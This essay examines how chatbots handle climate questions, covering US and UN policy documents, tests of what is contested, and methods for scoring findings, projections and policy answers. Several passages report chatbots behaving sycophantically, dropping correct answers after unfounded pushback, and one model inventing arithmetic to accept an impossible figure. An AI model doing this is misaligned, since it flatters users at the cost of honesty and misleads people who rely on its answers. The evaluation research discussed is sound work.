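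The plan tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that organisations can use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. NIST's web version of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) confirms that the White House wants the framework revised "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". In August 2026, more than a year after the plan, the page still listed the revision as in progress.

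The instruction may change less than it seems to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation, so there may be nothing to delete on that subject. The framework is also voluntary, so a company can still test whether its chatbot gets climate science right, whatever the document leaves out.

Global Witness describes Trump as "declaring that risks of AI misinforming users about climate change should not be mitigated", which goes further than the text. Removing a risk from official guidance doesn't forbid anyone to reduce it, although companies can infer that his government won't ask about it.

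A second document has more force because it affects what companies can sell to the government. The White House's *Executive Order 14319—Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), signed on the day the plan came out, warns that ideological biases built into AI "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output". Its main target is diversity, equity and inclusion. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws, sets out the two principles that language models bought by federal agencies have to meet:

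- **Truth-seeking.** The order defines this partly as giving priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, as Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers.

The order allows exceptions for national security systems. In a passage Axios quotes, it also advises caution about regulating how models work when companies sell them to private customers. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance in December 2025 on writing the two principles into contracts.

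The order could still affect the chatbots that the public uses. A company that sells one model to everybody has to consider what its largest customers dislike. If officials regard concern about climate change as dogma, the company might decide that vague answers on climate are safer. It could also sell the government a separate version, or conclude that "truth-seeking" requires clear answers on settled science. The order's wording supports that last reading, but a company may worry more about how officials will apply the order.

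According to CSET, the plan also directs NIST, a US government agency, to test whether Chinese models follow the Chinese Communist Party's line. Breitbart objected to a UN agency judging chatbots' answers on a political subject, but the Trump administration evidently thinks governments may do that in some cases.

### The United States and the UN climate bodies

US relations with the organisations behind the report were poor by COP31. The United States had rejoined UNESCO only in 2023 and was due to leave again on 31 December 2026. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he also ordered the country out of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty on limiting warming. In January 2026 he directed the government to leave dozens of other international bodies, including the UN climate convention and the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel.

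The COP30 declaration names the IPCC as a source of accurate and consistent information, and test-makers may use IPCC assessments to decide which chatbot answers are right. A government that has rejected the IPCC is unlikely to accept agreement with it as evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

Countries that remain in the UN process also argue about the IPCC. At COP31 they could not agree on when it should publish its next major assessment. Vulnerable countries wanted it by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. The dispute gave no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide drives warming, but it shows that governments care about when scientific findings are published as well as what the findings are.

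### Who decides what counts as disinformation?

The main criticism of "information integrity" is that it lets officials label disagreement as disinformation. The opinion article in the Dhaka Tribune accused the UN of using the Initiative to suppress debate. Chatbots repeat this charge to users who seem likely to welcome it. In the Global Witness test at COP30, Grok told the user who distrusted scientists that "misinformation" meant "anything questioning the narrative". Neither Grok nor ChatGPT mentioned the Initiative to the user who trusted institutions.

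Some people who speak for the campaign have made statements that critics can use against it with good reason. At COP30, Scaddan told UN News that disinformation undermines climate action in part by "questioning scientific consensus". She was describing organised disinformation campaigns that also attack researchers, and such campaigns exist. But scientists question consensus as part of their work, and are sometimes right to. A definition of disinformation has to depend on whether a claim is false or the speaker is lying, and questioning a consensus involves neither.

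Maria Clara Moraes, a social media campaigner whom the UN has named a "Verified Champion", went further and said it was disinformation to claim that conferences such as COP30 "don't make a difference". She gave "it's too slow" as another example. Whether the conferences achieve enough is a matter of judgement, and many people who want faster action think they don't. At COP31, UN News itself quoted a climate policy expert at the United Nations University who called the first week "a somewhat slow first half". Moraes is not a UN official and her remark is not UN policy, but UN News published it without comment.

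Campaign groups outside the UN can also stretch the term. Global Witness criticised Grok for suggesting a post in favour of carbon capture, saying that experts see promoting such technologies as a tactic of disinformation campaigns. Grok's draft did include a specific, checkable claim about falling costs. But the view that governments should spend more on carbon capture is a policy judgement, which isn't false just because an oil company shares it.

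Saier, the UN climate spokesperson who welcomed the Initiative in 2024, anticipated this problem. According to the headline on Grabien's clip of the remarks, *U.N. Climate Spox*, Saier called it disinformation to frame climate action as elitist. In the clip, Saier notes that misinformation and disinformation are spreading on social media, then speaks of "content undermining climate action" through narratives that frame it as elitist and remote from what the public needs. A listener could reasonably take this as an example of disinformation, but Saier did not explicitly call it that.

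Saier then said that the UN should avoid seeming to focus on "stuff that we just disagree with", and that it was better to focus on things that are "actually factually wrong". This is a good rule, but it would exclude the example Saier had just given. Whether climate action is elitist depends on who pays for it and who gets a say, and a voter whose heating bill has doubled may be right to call it that. Saier was also talking about the impression the UN gives and what it was "better to say", which a suspicious reader could take as being a little like public relations advice.

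The declaration's promises on free expression answer part of the criticism, and so does the Initiative's practice of mostly funding research. A definition of disinformation would answer more of it. The declaration doesn't give one, so each government that follows its call for "legal frameworks" can write its own, and some would misuse that freedom.

### What each side would make of a chatbot that gives way

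The documents differ in what they ask for and in how much force they have:

| Document | What it asks for | Does it cover chatbots' climate answers? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP30 declaration | Policies and research that promote accurate climate information | Not specifically | Political commitment |
| Priorities for Action on AI | Companies to assess their effect on climate information | Yes | Request |
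| Antalya AI pledge | Cleaner and better-measured AI | Not in its four main commitments | Voluntary |
| US AI Action Plan | Removal of climate change from the NIST framework | Indirectly | Instruction to an agency, about a voluntary guide |
| US order on "woke" AI | Truthful and neutral models for government use | Indirectly, through its rule on accuracy | Condition of federal contracts |

None of them specifies which answer a chatbot should give about carbon dioxide. Both sides say they want accuracy, and both would have reason to object if a model dropped a settled finding because a user disliked it. If a federal employee could get an official chatbot to abandon basic physics with one sentence, the model would not be "truth-seeking". The order's neutrality rule is less useful against sycophancy, because it covers judgements that developers build in on purpose, and sycophancy seems to be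 mostly an accident of training.

The two sides would be more likely to clash over a chatbot that recommended a coal tax and stuck to its recommendation. A supporter of the declaration might call this standing by a science-based policy, while a US official might call it ideological bias. The UNESCO-UCL researchers apparently did not test whether chatbots behave this way.

The documented reaction to the report came from the press. A government, legislator or party may have responded elsewhere, but the political positions described here all come from documents and remarks about AI or climate information in general, most of which predate the report.

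## Which climate questions have a right answer

There is no answer key for whether a country should tax carbon, and none of the press accounts shows the UNESCO-UCL researchers scoring chatbots on questions of that kind. As reported, they scored facts about the climate, judgements about whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, and predictions of what policies would do, checking the predictions against the simulator En-ROADS. Heath writes that the models did worse "when asked to make judgements", and the example that follows is the evidence task, not a request for opinions.

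Kitson quotes Perez-Ortiz urging care when people go beyond climate science and ask AI "what we should do about it". The low scores on pairs of policies support part of that warning, but even a model with a perfect score would have no special authority on what to do, because the decision also depends on who pays and how much people care about future generations. The same limit applies to experts. Verdadero told UN News that people should trust them more, and they do know better than most people what a tax would do, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide whether to have one.

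### Should researchers mark projections right or wrong?

A projection can have a right answer before anyone can observe the outcome. If someone deposits $100 at 3 per cent interest for ten years, the account will hold $134.39, and that sum is correct whether or not any bank offers 3 per cent. A question about a coal tax also has a right answer once it includes its assumptions. Given particular energy prices, economic growth and investor responses, warming falls by a definite amount, which anyone with the simulator can check.

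Marking questions on which experts might disagree can also be defended on practical grounds, because officials and voters will ask chatbots what climate policies achieve, and some will act on the answers. If researchers had left out all such questions, nobody would have learned that the models averaged 33.8 per cent on pairs of policies.

However, the comparison with a bank deposit works only if the question includes the assumptions. A question that asks only whether two taxes overlap leaves out assumptions such as the future price of wind power. The published accounts paraphrase the policy questions, so it is unclear whether the original wording mentioned En-ROADS or described its baseline. If it did neither, the models weren't told which future the researchers had in mind, and an answer based on a different but defensible future could be marked wrong.

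A simulator's output also differs from an observation. A run of En-ROADS can surprise its makers, but only by showing what follows from the assumptions they put in, whereas a thermometer reading can surprise them because it measures the actual temperature.

On a question about which gas drives warming, "accuracy" means agreement with the evidence, but when Kitson reports that models "achieved just 33.8% accuracy" on policy, it means agreement with En-ROADS. Describing the policy result as "agreement with En-ROADS" would let readers see what they would have to trust in order to accept it.

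The label would matter more if companies began to train their models on questions like these. Their chatbots could learn to present one simulator's assumptions as fact to users who had never heard of the simulator. Those users would then not see that modellers reasonably disagree, even though the test was meant to make climate advice more reliable.

Even so, the case for scoring projections is stronger than the case against. The objections are about missing assumptions and a misleading label, which researchers can fix. Leaving the questions unscored would not solve these problems and would let bad advice go unnoticed.

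### Two tests of what is contested

Teachers must also decide which questions to teach as having one answer. *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) distinguishes directive teaching, in which the teacher leads students to a particular conclusion, from nondirective teaching, in which the teacher takes no position. Marking a chatbot's answer right or wrong resembles directive teaching, because the researcher has already decided which conclusion the chatbot should reach.

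In 1981, the philosopher of education Robert Dearden proposed that a question is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". In 2008, Michael Hand defended this test, which they call the epistemic criterion. He starts from the premise that education should make students able and willing to think rationally. A rational person accepts a claim if the evidence is good enough, and otherwise doesn't. Teachers should therefore encourage students to accept well-supported claims, and leave a question open when the evidence doesn't settle it. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections to the criterion and rejects one that he calls "the value worry".

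The main alternative is the behavioural criterion, which counts a question as controversial if people in society actually argue about it. *Drawing the Boundaries of Controversy* (Enzmann, Jäger and Lindau, 2026) traces this criterion to a 1975 work by Charles Bailey. Supporters of the criterion point out that students will meet these arguments outside school and need practice handling them. It is also likely to appeal to people who distrust UNESCO, because nobody has to decide which views are reasonable.

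The two criteria give different results for four claims about climate change. In the table, "carbon tax" means a charge on carbon dioxide from any fuel, and "coal tax" means a tax on coal alone.

| Claim | Epistemic criterion: can informed people reasonably disagree? | Behavioural criterion: does the public disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide is the main driver of current warming | No | Yes |
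| A carbon tax lowers warming | About the size of the effect, but hardly about the direction | Yes |
| A carbon tax and a coal tax overlap | In some cases | Hardly anyone discusses it |
| Governments should adopt a carbon tax | Yes | Yes |

#### Carbon dioxide

The criteria differ most on carbon dioxide. Enzmann and colleagues treat denial of human-caused climate change as rationally indefensible because experts broadly agree that humans cause it. But people do deny it, and one of the texts in their study, based on material from the party Alternative für Deutschland, disputes that humans cause the warming. Under the behavioural criterion, a researcher could not mark a chatbot wrong for agreeing with that text.

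Dearden objected to the behavioural criterion because children dispute the capitals of countries without making the answers uncertain. He also feared that people would come to treat truth as whatever some group believes. For chatbots, the criterion would also make the answer key depend on the place. A geography teacher in the study by Enzmann and colleagues observed that people discuss topics differently in different regions, mentioning Germany's coal-mining areas. Knowing this is useful for planning a lesson, but it would be absurd for a statement about the atmosphere to have a right answer in Hamburg but not in a mining town.

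The behavioural criterion also gives people an incentive to start disputes. A company could stop chatbots from giving a firm answer about its product by paying enough people to dispute that answer.

#### Whether a carbon tax lowers warming

This claim is about both the direction and the size of the tax's effect. The direction is hard to dispute for a broad tax, since it makes every fuel more expensive in proportion to the carbon dioxide it releases. Some factories may move to countries without the tax, which would cancel part of the benefit, but the tax would increase warming only if emissions rose more abroad than they fell at home.

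The size of the effect is a separate question. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. If a large American state adopted a tax that prevented 0.3 billion tonnes of emissions a year for 75 years, it would prevent 22.5 billion tonnes in total and avoid about 0.01°C of warming. That effect is real, but too small to measure against the natural variation in temperature.

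People who say that a local carbon tax "does nothing" for the climate are therefore wrong about the direction but nearly right about the size. If "lowers warming" were the only correct answer, they would get no credit for that, while someone who thought the state's tax would avoid a whole degree would get full marks.

#### Whether the two taxes overlap

A carbon tax already makes coal more expensive, so a separate coal tax charges for some of the same emissions twice. If a country has 100 coal plants, and the carbon tax alone would close 60 and the coal tax alone would close 50, no reasonable person could dispute that their effects overlap, because together they can't close 110. But if each small tax would close only five plants alone, the combined effect is less certain. Together they might make coal power more expensive than wind and close 20. The epistemic criterion therefore gives a clear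 result for some versions of this question but not for others.

The behavioural criterion gives the wrong result for a different reason. Almost nobody outside energy economics has an opinion on whether these taxes overlap, so the question is not controversial and a researcher may mark it as though it had one answer. Anders and Shudak quote Hand's objection that many open questions are "too remote from people's practical or theoretical concerns" to cause much dispute. This applies to most of the UNESCO-UCL questions about pairs of policies, which look like neutral technical questions partly because so few people have thought about them.

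#### Whether governments should adopt a carbon tax

This question is open under both criteria, but if public opinion changed, it would stay open only under the epistemic criterion. If 95 per cent of voters in a country came to support the tax, support would become the right answer there under the behavioural criterion, and a chatbot that listed good arguments against the tax would lose marks.

The teacher educators in the study by Enzmann and colleagues disagreed in a similar way about the European Union's ban on some single-use plastics, including straws. Some thought it suitable for debate because it came out of real political decisions, while others thought there was nothing left to debate because the EU had already decided. But people can still debate whether a law is a good idea after it takes effect.

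An open question can still involve claims that are right or wrong. Someone might oppose a carbon tax because it would raise heating bills, or because they believe carbon dioxide doesn't warm the planet. Researchers shouldn't grade opposition to the tax as right or wrong, but the belief about carbon dioxide is false, and a chatbot should be able to tell the user so without taking a side on the tax.

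### Who decides what is reasonable?

The weakness of Hand's criterion is that somebody has to judge which views are contrary to reason, and people who dislike the judgement will call it political. Anders and Shudak propose a further requirement, the theoretic criterion. A question is controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields can't agree on it. This is easier to check, because researchers can survey experts or read their publications.

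Relying on expert agreement works well for questions about carbon dioxide, where climate scientists are the obvious experts. For questions about overlapping taxes, energy modellers could be asked how often their simulators give different results. It is unclear whether anyone is an expert on whether to adopt a carbon tax. In 2019 thousands of American economists signed a statement in favour of one. Their agreement is good evidence that the tax is a cheap way to reduce emissions, which economists study. It is weaker evidence that a country should adopt the tax, because a voter may care more about mining towns than about the cost of reducing emissions.

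Enzmann and colleagues studied how people draw these lines in practice. In May 2025 they gave 23 teacher educators in Germany ten short texts about responses to climate change. Working in five groups, the participants sorted the texts into those they judged equally valid and suitable for a class discussion and those that teachers could exclude. The texts ranged from one about a carbon price that returns all the money to citizens to one claiming that climate protesters are hysterical.

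The researchers then matched the participants' reasons to criteria from the philosophical debate. They found 66 passages that fitted the behavioural criterion, 59 the theoretic one and only 23 the epistemic one. One participant feared that leaving out a view held by part of society could bring an accusation of "indoctrination", which a company that sells chatbots to people of all political views has at least as much reason to fear.

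When participants did reason from the evidence, they separated settled questions from debatable ones much as Hand's criterion would. They treated the human cause of climate change as a fact, and bans, regulations and economic measures as suitable for debate. Appealing to expert opinion did not always produce agreement. Some participants wanted to include a text on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight because scientists discuss the idea, while others wanted to exclude it because they thought there was too little science behind it. The workshops involved only 23 people in one country, so the counts provide little evidence about teachers in general. They also measure how often a type of reason came up, not how important it was to participants.

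### Grades between settled and open

Both criteria sort questions into open and closed, and many climate claims are somewhere in between. The IPCC has a more detailed vocabulary. Its authors state their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they also use fixed terms for it, including these:

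| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

Some findings need no such qualification. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, and estimated that carbon dioxide was the largest contributor.

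The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is less certain. In the same assessment, the IPCC put it at 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. These ranges help define what counts as a "reasonable" estimate. Respectable evidence supports an estimate of 2.3°C, even though it is outside the likely range, but a great deal of evidence contradicts an estimate of 0.5°C.

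The IPCC also grades claims about policy. In its 2022 assessment, it expressed high confidence that economic instruments, which include carbon taxes, have been effective in reducing emissions. It expressed only medium confidence in the more detailed finding that carbon prices had encouraged cheap reductions but, by themselves and at the prices of the time, had done less to promote expensive ones. The IPCC does not grade whether governments should adopt a carbon tax, because its role is to inform policy without prescribing it.

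Adding likelihood grades to an answer key that contains only "true" and "false" would let researchers tell whether a chatbot was right to weaken a claim. Suppose a chatbot calls a finding certain, then only likely after the user objects without giving a reason. The second answer is better if the IPCC rates the finding as likely, but worse if the IPCC rates it as virtually certain.

The IPCC's authors assign the grades using their own judgement, but they have to explain each one in the chapters of the assessment, so a critic can dispute the evidence for a particular rating. That is much harder to do when an answer key only marks an answer "correct".

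### How values enter a cost-benefit claim

People who accept all the same forecasts can still disagree about whether the benefits of a carbon tax outweigh its costs, because the costs come soon and many of the benefits come decades later. Economists compare the two with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year people have to wait for it.

Suppose a tax costs $100 today and prevents $1,000 of damage in 2100, 74 years from now. An economist calculates what that benefit is worth today by dividing $1,000 by (1 + r)^74, where r is the discount rate.

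| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 in 2100 | Worth paying $100? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $231 | Yes |
| 5% | $27 | No |

The answer changes from yes to no at about 3.2 per cent, although the climate and the tax are the same in both rows.

A standard formula for the rate is r = δ + ηg, where g is a forecast of growth in income per person. The other two quantities are largely ethical. Delta (δ) is how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later, and eta (η) is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer.

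Suppose two economists both expect growth of 1.5 per cent a year. One thinks that people born in 2080 matter almost as much as people alive now, and chooses a δ of 0.5 per cent and an η of 1, which gives a discount rate of 2 per cent. The other gives more weight to the present and to the fact that future people will probably be richer, and chooses a δ of 2 per cent and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5 per cent. They disagree about the tax even though they agree on every forecast.

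Some economists prefer to take the discount rate from financial markets, where people reveal how they actually trade the present against the future. This uses data in place of a philosophical argument, but deciding that the data is relevant is itself a philosophical judgment. People who save for retirement are choosing between their own present and their own future, and it isn't obvious that their choices should determine how much to spend on strangers not yet born.

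Values also affect how people weigh costs in the present. One of the texts in the study by Enzmann and colleagues proposed a carbon price with the revenue shared equally among citizens. Suppose a rich household emits 20 tonnes a year, a poor one emits five, and neither changes its habits. At $50 a tonne, they pay $1,000 and $250, and each gets back $625, so the poor household gains $375 and the rich one loses $375. Those amounts are arithmetic, but whether the transfer counts for or against the policy depends on what one thinks of redistribution.

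A researcher could fairly mark a chatbot's answer on whether the benefits of a carbon tax exceed its costs at a stated discount rate. But a chatbot that just says the tax is worth it has chosen a rate for the user, probably without mentioning that there was a choice.

### Is the consensus neutral?

Some critics think chatbots routinely hide choices like this. The most detailed version of this complaint on Judith Curry's website is *The Anthropic Framing of a Climate Realism LLM Design*. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, not Curry, wrote it in December 2025 after a long exchange with a user, drawing on Curry's book *Climate Uncertainty and Risk*.

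The user had shown the model a US Department of Energy report by a group of scientists including Curry. The model described the report as "a specific viewpoint within climate science" and treated the IPCC's assessments as the baseline. The user replied that these assumptions were "ideological science, not science". The model then conceded that its first response had been wrong. Models concede so readily that this concession does not strengthen the argument.

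The document argues that a chatbot takes a side when it calls one position mainstream and another a viewpoint, because the mainstream position is then treated as neutral and only the dissenter's uncertainties get attention. It connects this to two attitudes to risk from Curry's book. Under the precautionary principle, which is part of the UN climate convention, governments should not wait for full certainty before they act against serious threats. Under the proactionary principle, they should accept more risk, encourage innovation and adapt as they learn. According to the document, chatbots present policies that follow from precaution as if they were scientific findings.

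This last criticism is a good one where it applies. How much risk to accept is a question of values, so a chatbot is wrong to tell users that science requires the precautionary answer. But the document exaggerates the contrast by describing precaution as "safety at all costs". The passage of the UN convention that contains the precautionary principle also says that climate policies should be cost-effective.

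An experiment in the document shows how facts and values get mixed up. In 2023 a user asked Google's chatbot Bard about California's planned bullet train and climate change. Bard replied that the train would prevent 102 million tonnes of emissions over its first 50 years and create 100,000 jobs. The user then told Bard to answer from principles based on the writings of Curry and three other critics of mainstream climate policy. This time Bard said that the train would have a limited impact on the climate and that other climate policies would be a better use of the money.

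The two claims about the climate are compatible, although the document treats the second answer as correcting a bias in the first. By the IPCC's estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, preventing 102 million tonnes would avoid about 0.00005°C, which is certainly limited. The first answer left out the costs and gave no sense of scale, so the user had reason to be dissatisfied. The second added a judgement about how to spend money, which was almost inevitable because the principles included critics' claims about exaggerated risks and excessive costs. Bard had followed instructions, which is not evidence that its new answer was more balanced.

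The usual reply to the broader complaint is that treating consensus and dissent alike produces false balance. If 19 studies support a claim and one contradicts it, a chatbot that gives each side a paragraph leaves the user thinking the evidence is about even. The 19 studies deserve more space because of the evidence in them. Calling the other study a minority view is accurate, and leaving out the label would mislead the user.

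This reply is convincing about carbon dioxide but not about the choice between precaution and risk-taking, where neither side has better evidence because the disagreement is not mainly about evidence. The document's own proposals support this distinction. It recommends that models separate observations, theories, projections and policy recommendations, and that they present competing approaches to risk without "privileging one as 'mainstream'". That is sensible for policy recommendations, but treating observations the same way would disregard the separation.

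The document also recommends that chatbots mention the IPCC's ratings when they discuss extreme scenarios, which would help users a good deal. But it gets the ratings wrong. It quotes the user's claim that every catastrophe in the IPCC's 2013 assessment was very unlikely, exceptionally unlikely "and/or has low confidence". Low confidence means that the evidence is too weak to say much either way, which might worry a cautious person more than a low probability would. The ratings also change. In 2013 the IPCC considered a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents very unlikely this century, but by 2021 it had only medium confidence that a collapse would not happen before 2100.

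A firm answer can still include discussion of dissenting views. Enzmann and colleagues point out that teachers can discuss a claim in class without presenting it as one of several equally valid views, for example by having students examine the persuasive techniques in a text that denies climate change. A chatbot can likewise explain why some people doubt that carbon dioxide drives warming, go through each of their arguments, and still tell the user that those arguments are wrong.

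## Ways to score findings, projections and policy judgements

A test that covers settled findings, projections and policy judgements needs more than one scoring method. Accuracy, with some additions, works for settled findings. Projections need an answer key that shows how far simulators disagree. For policy judgements, researchers can score how well a chatbot treats each side, regardless of which side it seems to favour.

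### Settled findings

Accuracy on neutral questions is still the natural first measure. Two further rates measure how a model responds when the user challenges its answer. The drop rate is the share of right answers that the model drops after unfounded pushback. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after the user presents sound evidence. The UNESCO-UCL pushback test measured something close to a drop rate but did not measure a correction rate.

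The table shows three invented chatbots that each answer 1,000 questions and get 900 right. Researchers then dispute all the right answers without good grounds and present sound evidence against all the wrong ones.

| Chatbot | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 0 of 900 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 900 |
| Careful | 45 of 900 (5%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 935 |
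| Agreeable | 300 of 900 (33%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 690 |

The stubborn chatbot has the best drop rate, but the careful one ends with 35 more right answers. The agreeable chatbot would look best on correction rate alone, so researchers have to publish both rates.

The last column gives each chatbot a single score, but that score depends on how often users are right. If users disputed only 90 of the 900 right answers, the agreeable chatbot would drop about 30 of them and still correct 90 wrong ones, ending with 960 right answers. It would then score higher than the stubborn one, although neither had changed its behaviour.

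The correction rate is hard to measure in accurate models. A model that answers 96 per cent of textbook questions correctly gives only four wrong answers per hundred, so a single correction changes the rate by 25 percentage points. Researchers can ask harder questions, or insert a mistake into the conversation as though the model had made it, but a model may respond differently to an inserted mistake than to its own.

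Choosing what evidence to show the model is also hard, because a model that can't search can't tell a real study from an invented one. A fair test would let the model look things up, or would use evidence it can check itself, such as an arithmetic error.

### Pushback from both directions

Researchers should measure the drop rate separately for users who deny or play down warming and for users who overstate it. A model that yields to both groups is unreliable, and if it yields mostly to one, it is also biased.

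The two sets of false claims need to be about equally implausible, which is hard to arrange. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, 0.5°C and 5.5°C of warming are equally far from the IPCC's best estimate of 3°C. But the IPCC's very likely range is 2 to 5°C, so the evidence against 0.5°C is much stronger. A model that yielded more often to the user who said 5.5°C might simply be responding to that difference in evidence.

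In 2025 Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *EcoEval*, tried something similar on eight commercial models (their results name nine). They asked each model for a climate figure, then asked again while stating a belief in a wrong one. The wrong figure was half the true one, double it, or half of it with the sign reversed. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies:

| User's false figure | Model corrected the user | Model moved towards the user | Model only pointed to other sources |
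|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true figure | 65.0% | 31.7% | 3.3% |
| Double the true figure | 79.4% | 18.9% | 1.7% |
| Half, with the sign reversed | 87.8% | 10.6% | 1.7% |

The models accepted false figures more often when they were too low, but this doesn't show that the models lean towards denial. A low figure is sometimes the alarming one, as when a user halves the amount of carbon dioxide that the world can still emit under a climate target. Doubling also changes a number more than halving does, since a true figure of 100 becomes 200 or 50, and it can produce an impossible figure. One question asked what percentage of the planet's extra heat the oceans had absorbed, and the doubled answer was 180 per cent. Llama 4 Scout invented arithmetic to support this figure and accepted it.

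In another part of the study, the user challenged the model's first answer. The models gave way in 8.3 per cent of conversations when the user just said "I don't think that is true", and in 22.8 per cent when the user claimed to have read a figure twice as high. In the UNESCO-UCL test, models dropped about a quarter of their right answers at the first objection, well above the 8.3 per cent here. Drop rates evidently depend a lot on the questions and the marking, so comparing them across tests is risky.

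A model can also seem to improve when the user states a wrong belief. On 20 simple two-option questions, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 95 to 100 per cent, a difference of one question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 90 to 100, a difference of two. When asked neutrally, Claude had said that deforestation emits less than all passenger cars, but it corrected a user who believed the same thing. Researchers need many questions and several wordings of each before they can attribute such changes to the user's opinion.

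Another weakness is that GPT-4.1-mini, which marked the replies, was also one of the models tested, and Lechtenbörger and colleagues found it to be among the most sycophantic. It may therefore mark sycophancy in other models too leniently. People could check this by marking a sample of the replies.

*EcoEval* also covers fabricated content in both directions. The models received requests to invent data or build false stories, some denying human-caused climate change and some exaggerating it. This table gives the share that they refused:

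| Requested text | Denial refused | Exaggeration refused |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Scientific paper | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| Tweet | 20.8% | 22.5% |

Only Claude 4 Sonnet refused more than half of the requests. In articles and papers, the models refused requests for climate denial about twice as often as requests for exaggeration, which a climate sceptic could fairly call a double standard. But the numbers are small. If eight models each received 15 prompts of each type, they refused 20 requests for denial and 11 for exaggeration in newspaper articles. For tweets, they refused exaggeration slightly more often. A refusal rate also has the same flaw as a drop rate, because a chatbot that refused to write anything about climate would score perfectly. Adding legitimate requests, such as a lesson on spotting false climate claims, would identify such a chatbot.

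### Projections

The answer key for the UNESCO-UCL policy questions came from one simulator, En-ROADS. Researchers could instead run each question through several simulators and use the share of simulators that produce each answer as the key. The AI model would then give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one.

Suppose that four of five simulators calculate that two measures achieve less together than the sum of their separate effects, and one calculates that they achieve the same. The key is then 0 for "more", 0.8 for "less" and 0.2 for "the same". To score a model, researchers subtract the key from the model's probability for each answer, square the three differences and add them up:

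score = (p<sub>more</sub> − 0)² + (p<sub>less</sub> − 0.8)² + (p<sub>same</sub> − 0.2)²

Lower scores are better. A model that is certain of "less" is off by 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so it scores 0 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. A model that gives each answer a probability of one third is off by about 0.33, 0.47 and 0.13, so it scores about 0.35. The next table adds other answers and a second case, in which two simulators calculate "more", two "less" and one "the same".

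| Model's answer | Four of five agree (0, 0.8, 0.2) | Simulators split (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of "less" | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Certain of "the same" | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| Certain of "more" | 1.68 | 0.56 |
| One third each | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Same as the key | 0 | 0 |

A model scores better by being confident when the simulators mostly agree and by admitting uncertainty when they don't. An answer key from one simulator can't show whether the simulators agree, so when they are split, a model that was certain of "less" would be marked right or wrong depending on which simulator the researchers had happened to choose.

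Squaring the differences also removes an incentive for a model to overstate its confidence. Suppose a model estimates an 80 per cent chance that a simulator will calculate "less" and a 20 per cent chance of "the same", and researchers check it against one simulator picked at random. If they added up the plain differences, the model would score best on average by giving "less" 100 per cent. With squared differences, it scores best by giving 80 and 20. Weather forecasters have long used a version of this method, the Brier score, for the same reason.

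The main weakness is that simulators may share assumptions. Modellers often draw on the same historical data and each other's cost estimates, so five simulators may provide fewer than five independent estimates. Suppose three of the four that calculate "less" use the same forecast of wind prices. If researchers count those three as one, "less" has two votes and "the same" has one. The model that gave "less" a probability of 100% then scores 0.22, the same as the model that gave each answer a third, because its advantage came entirely from counting one price forecast three times.

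Researchers could reduce the problem by grouping simulators that share important inputs, or by running each one with both high and low prices. Neither method is neutral, since someone has to decide which inputs are important and which prices are plausible, but critics could see those choices and recalculate the scores.

Even if the simulators are independent, agreement among four out of five doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of being right, because all five could leave out the same thing. The score measures agreement with the range of modellers' views, which is still more informative than agreement with one modeller. Simulators that divide the world into regions must be given the same global coal tax as one that doesn't, and all of them must use the same margin for counting results as "the same". Researchers should also publish the score for giving identical probabilities on every question,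 because a lopsided answer key could make that score high.

### Policy judgements

For a policy judgement, researchers can compare how a chatbot treats people on opposite sides. For example, one user asks for the best argument for a carbon tax and another for the best argument against it. A grader then scores whether the two answers are equally detailed and well supported, regardless of their conclusions.

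Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of this kind, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts ask for persuasive essays, stories, jokes, analysis and opinions, among other things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three points:

- **Even-handedness:** whether the model engaged with both requests in similar depth and with evidence of similar strength
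- **Opposing perspectives:** whether it acknowledged counter-arguments
- **Refusals:** whether it declined to help.

Even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of its answers, compared with 35 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Llama 4 refused most often, 9 per cent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, so the comparison was not quite like for like. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make an appreciable difference.

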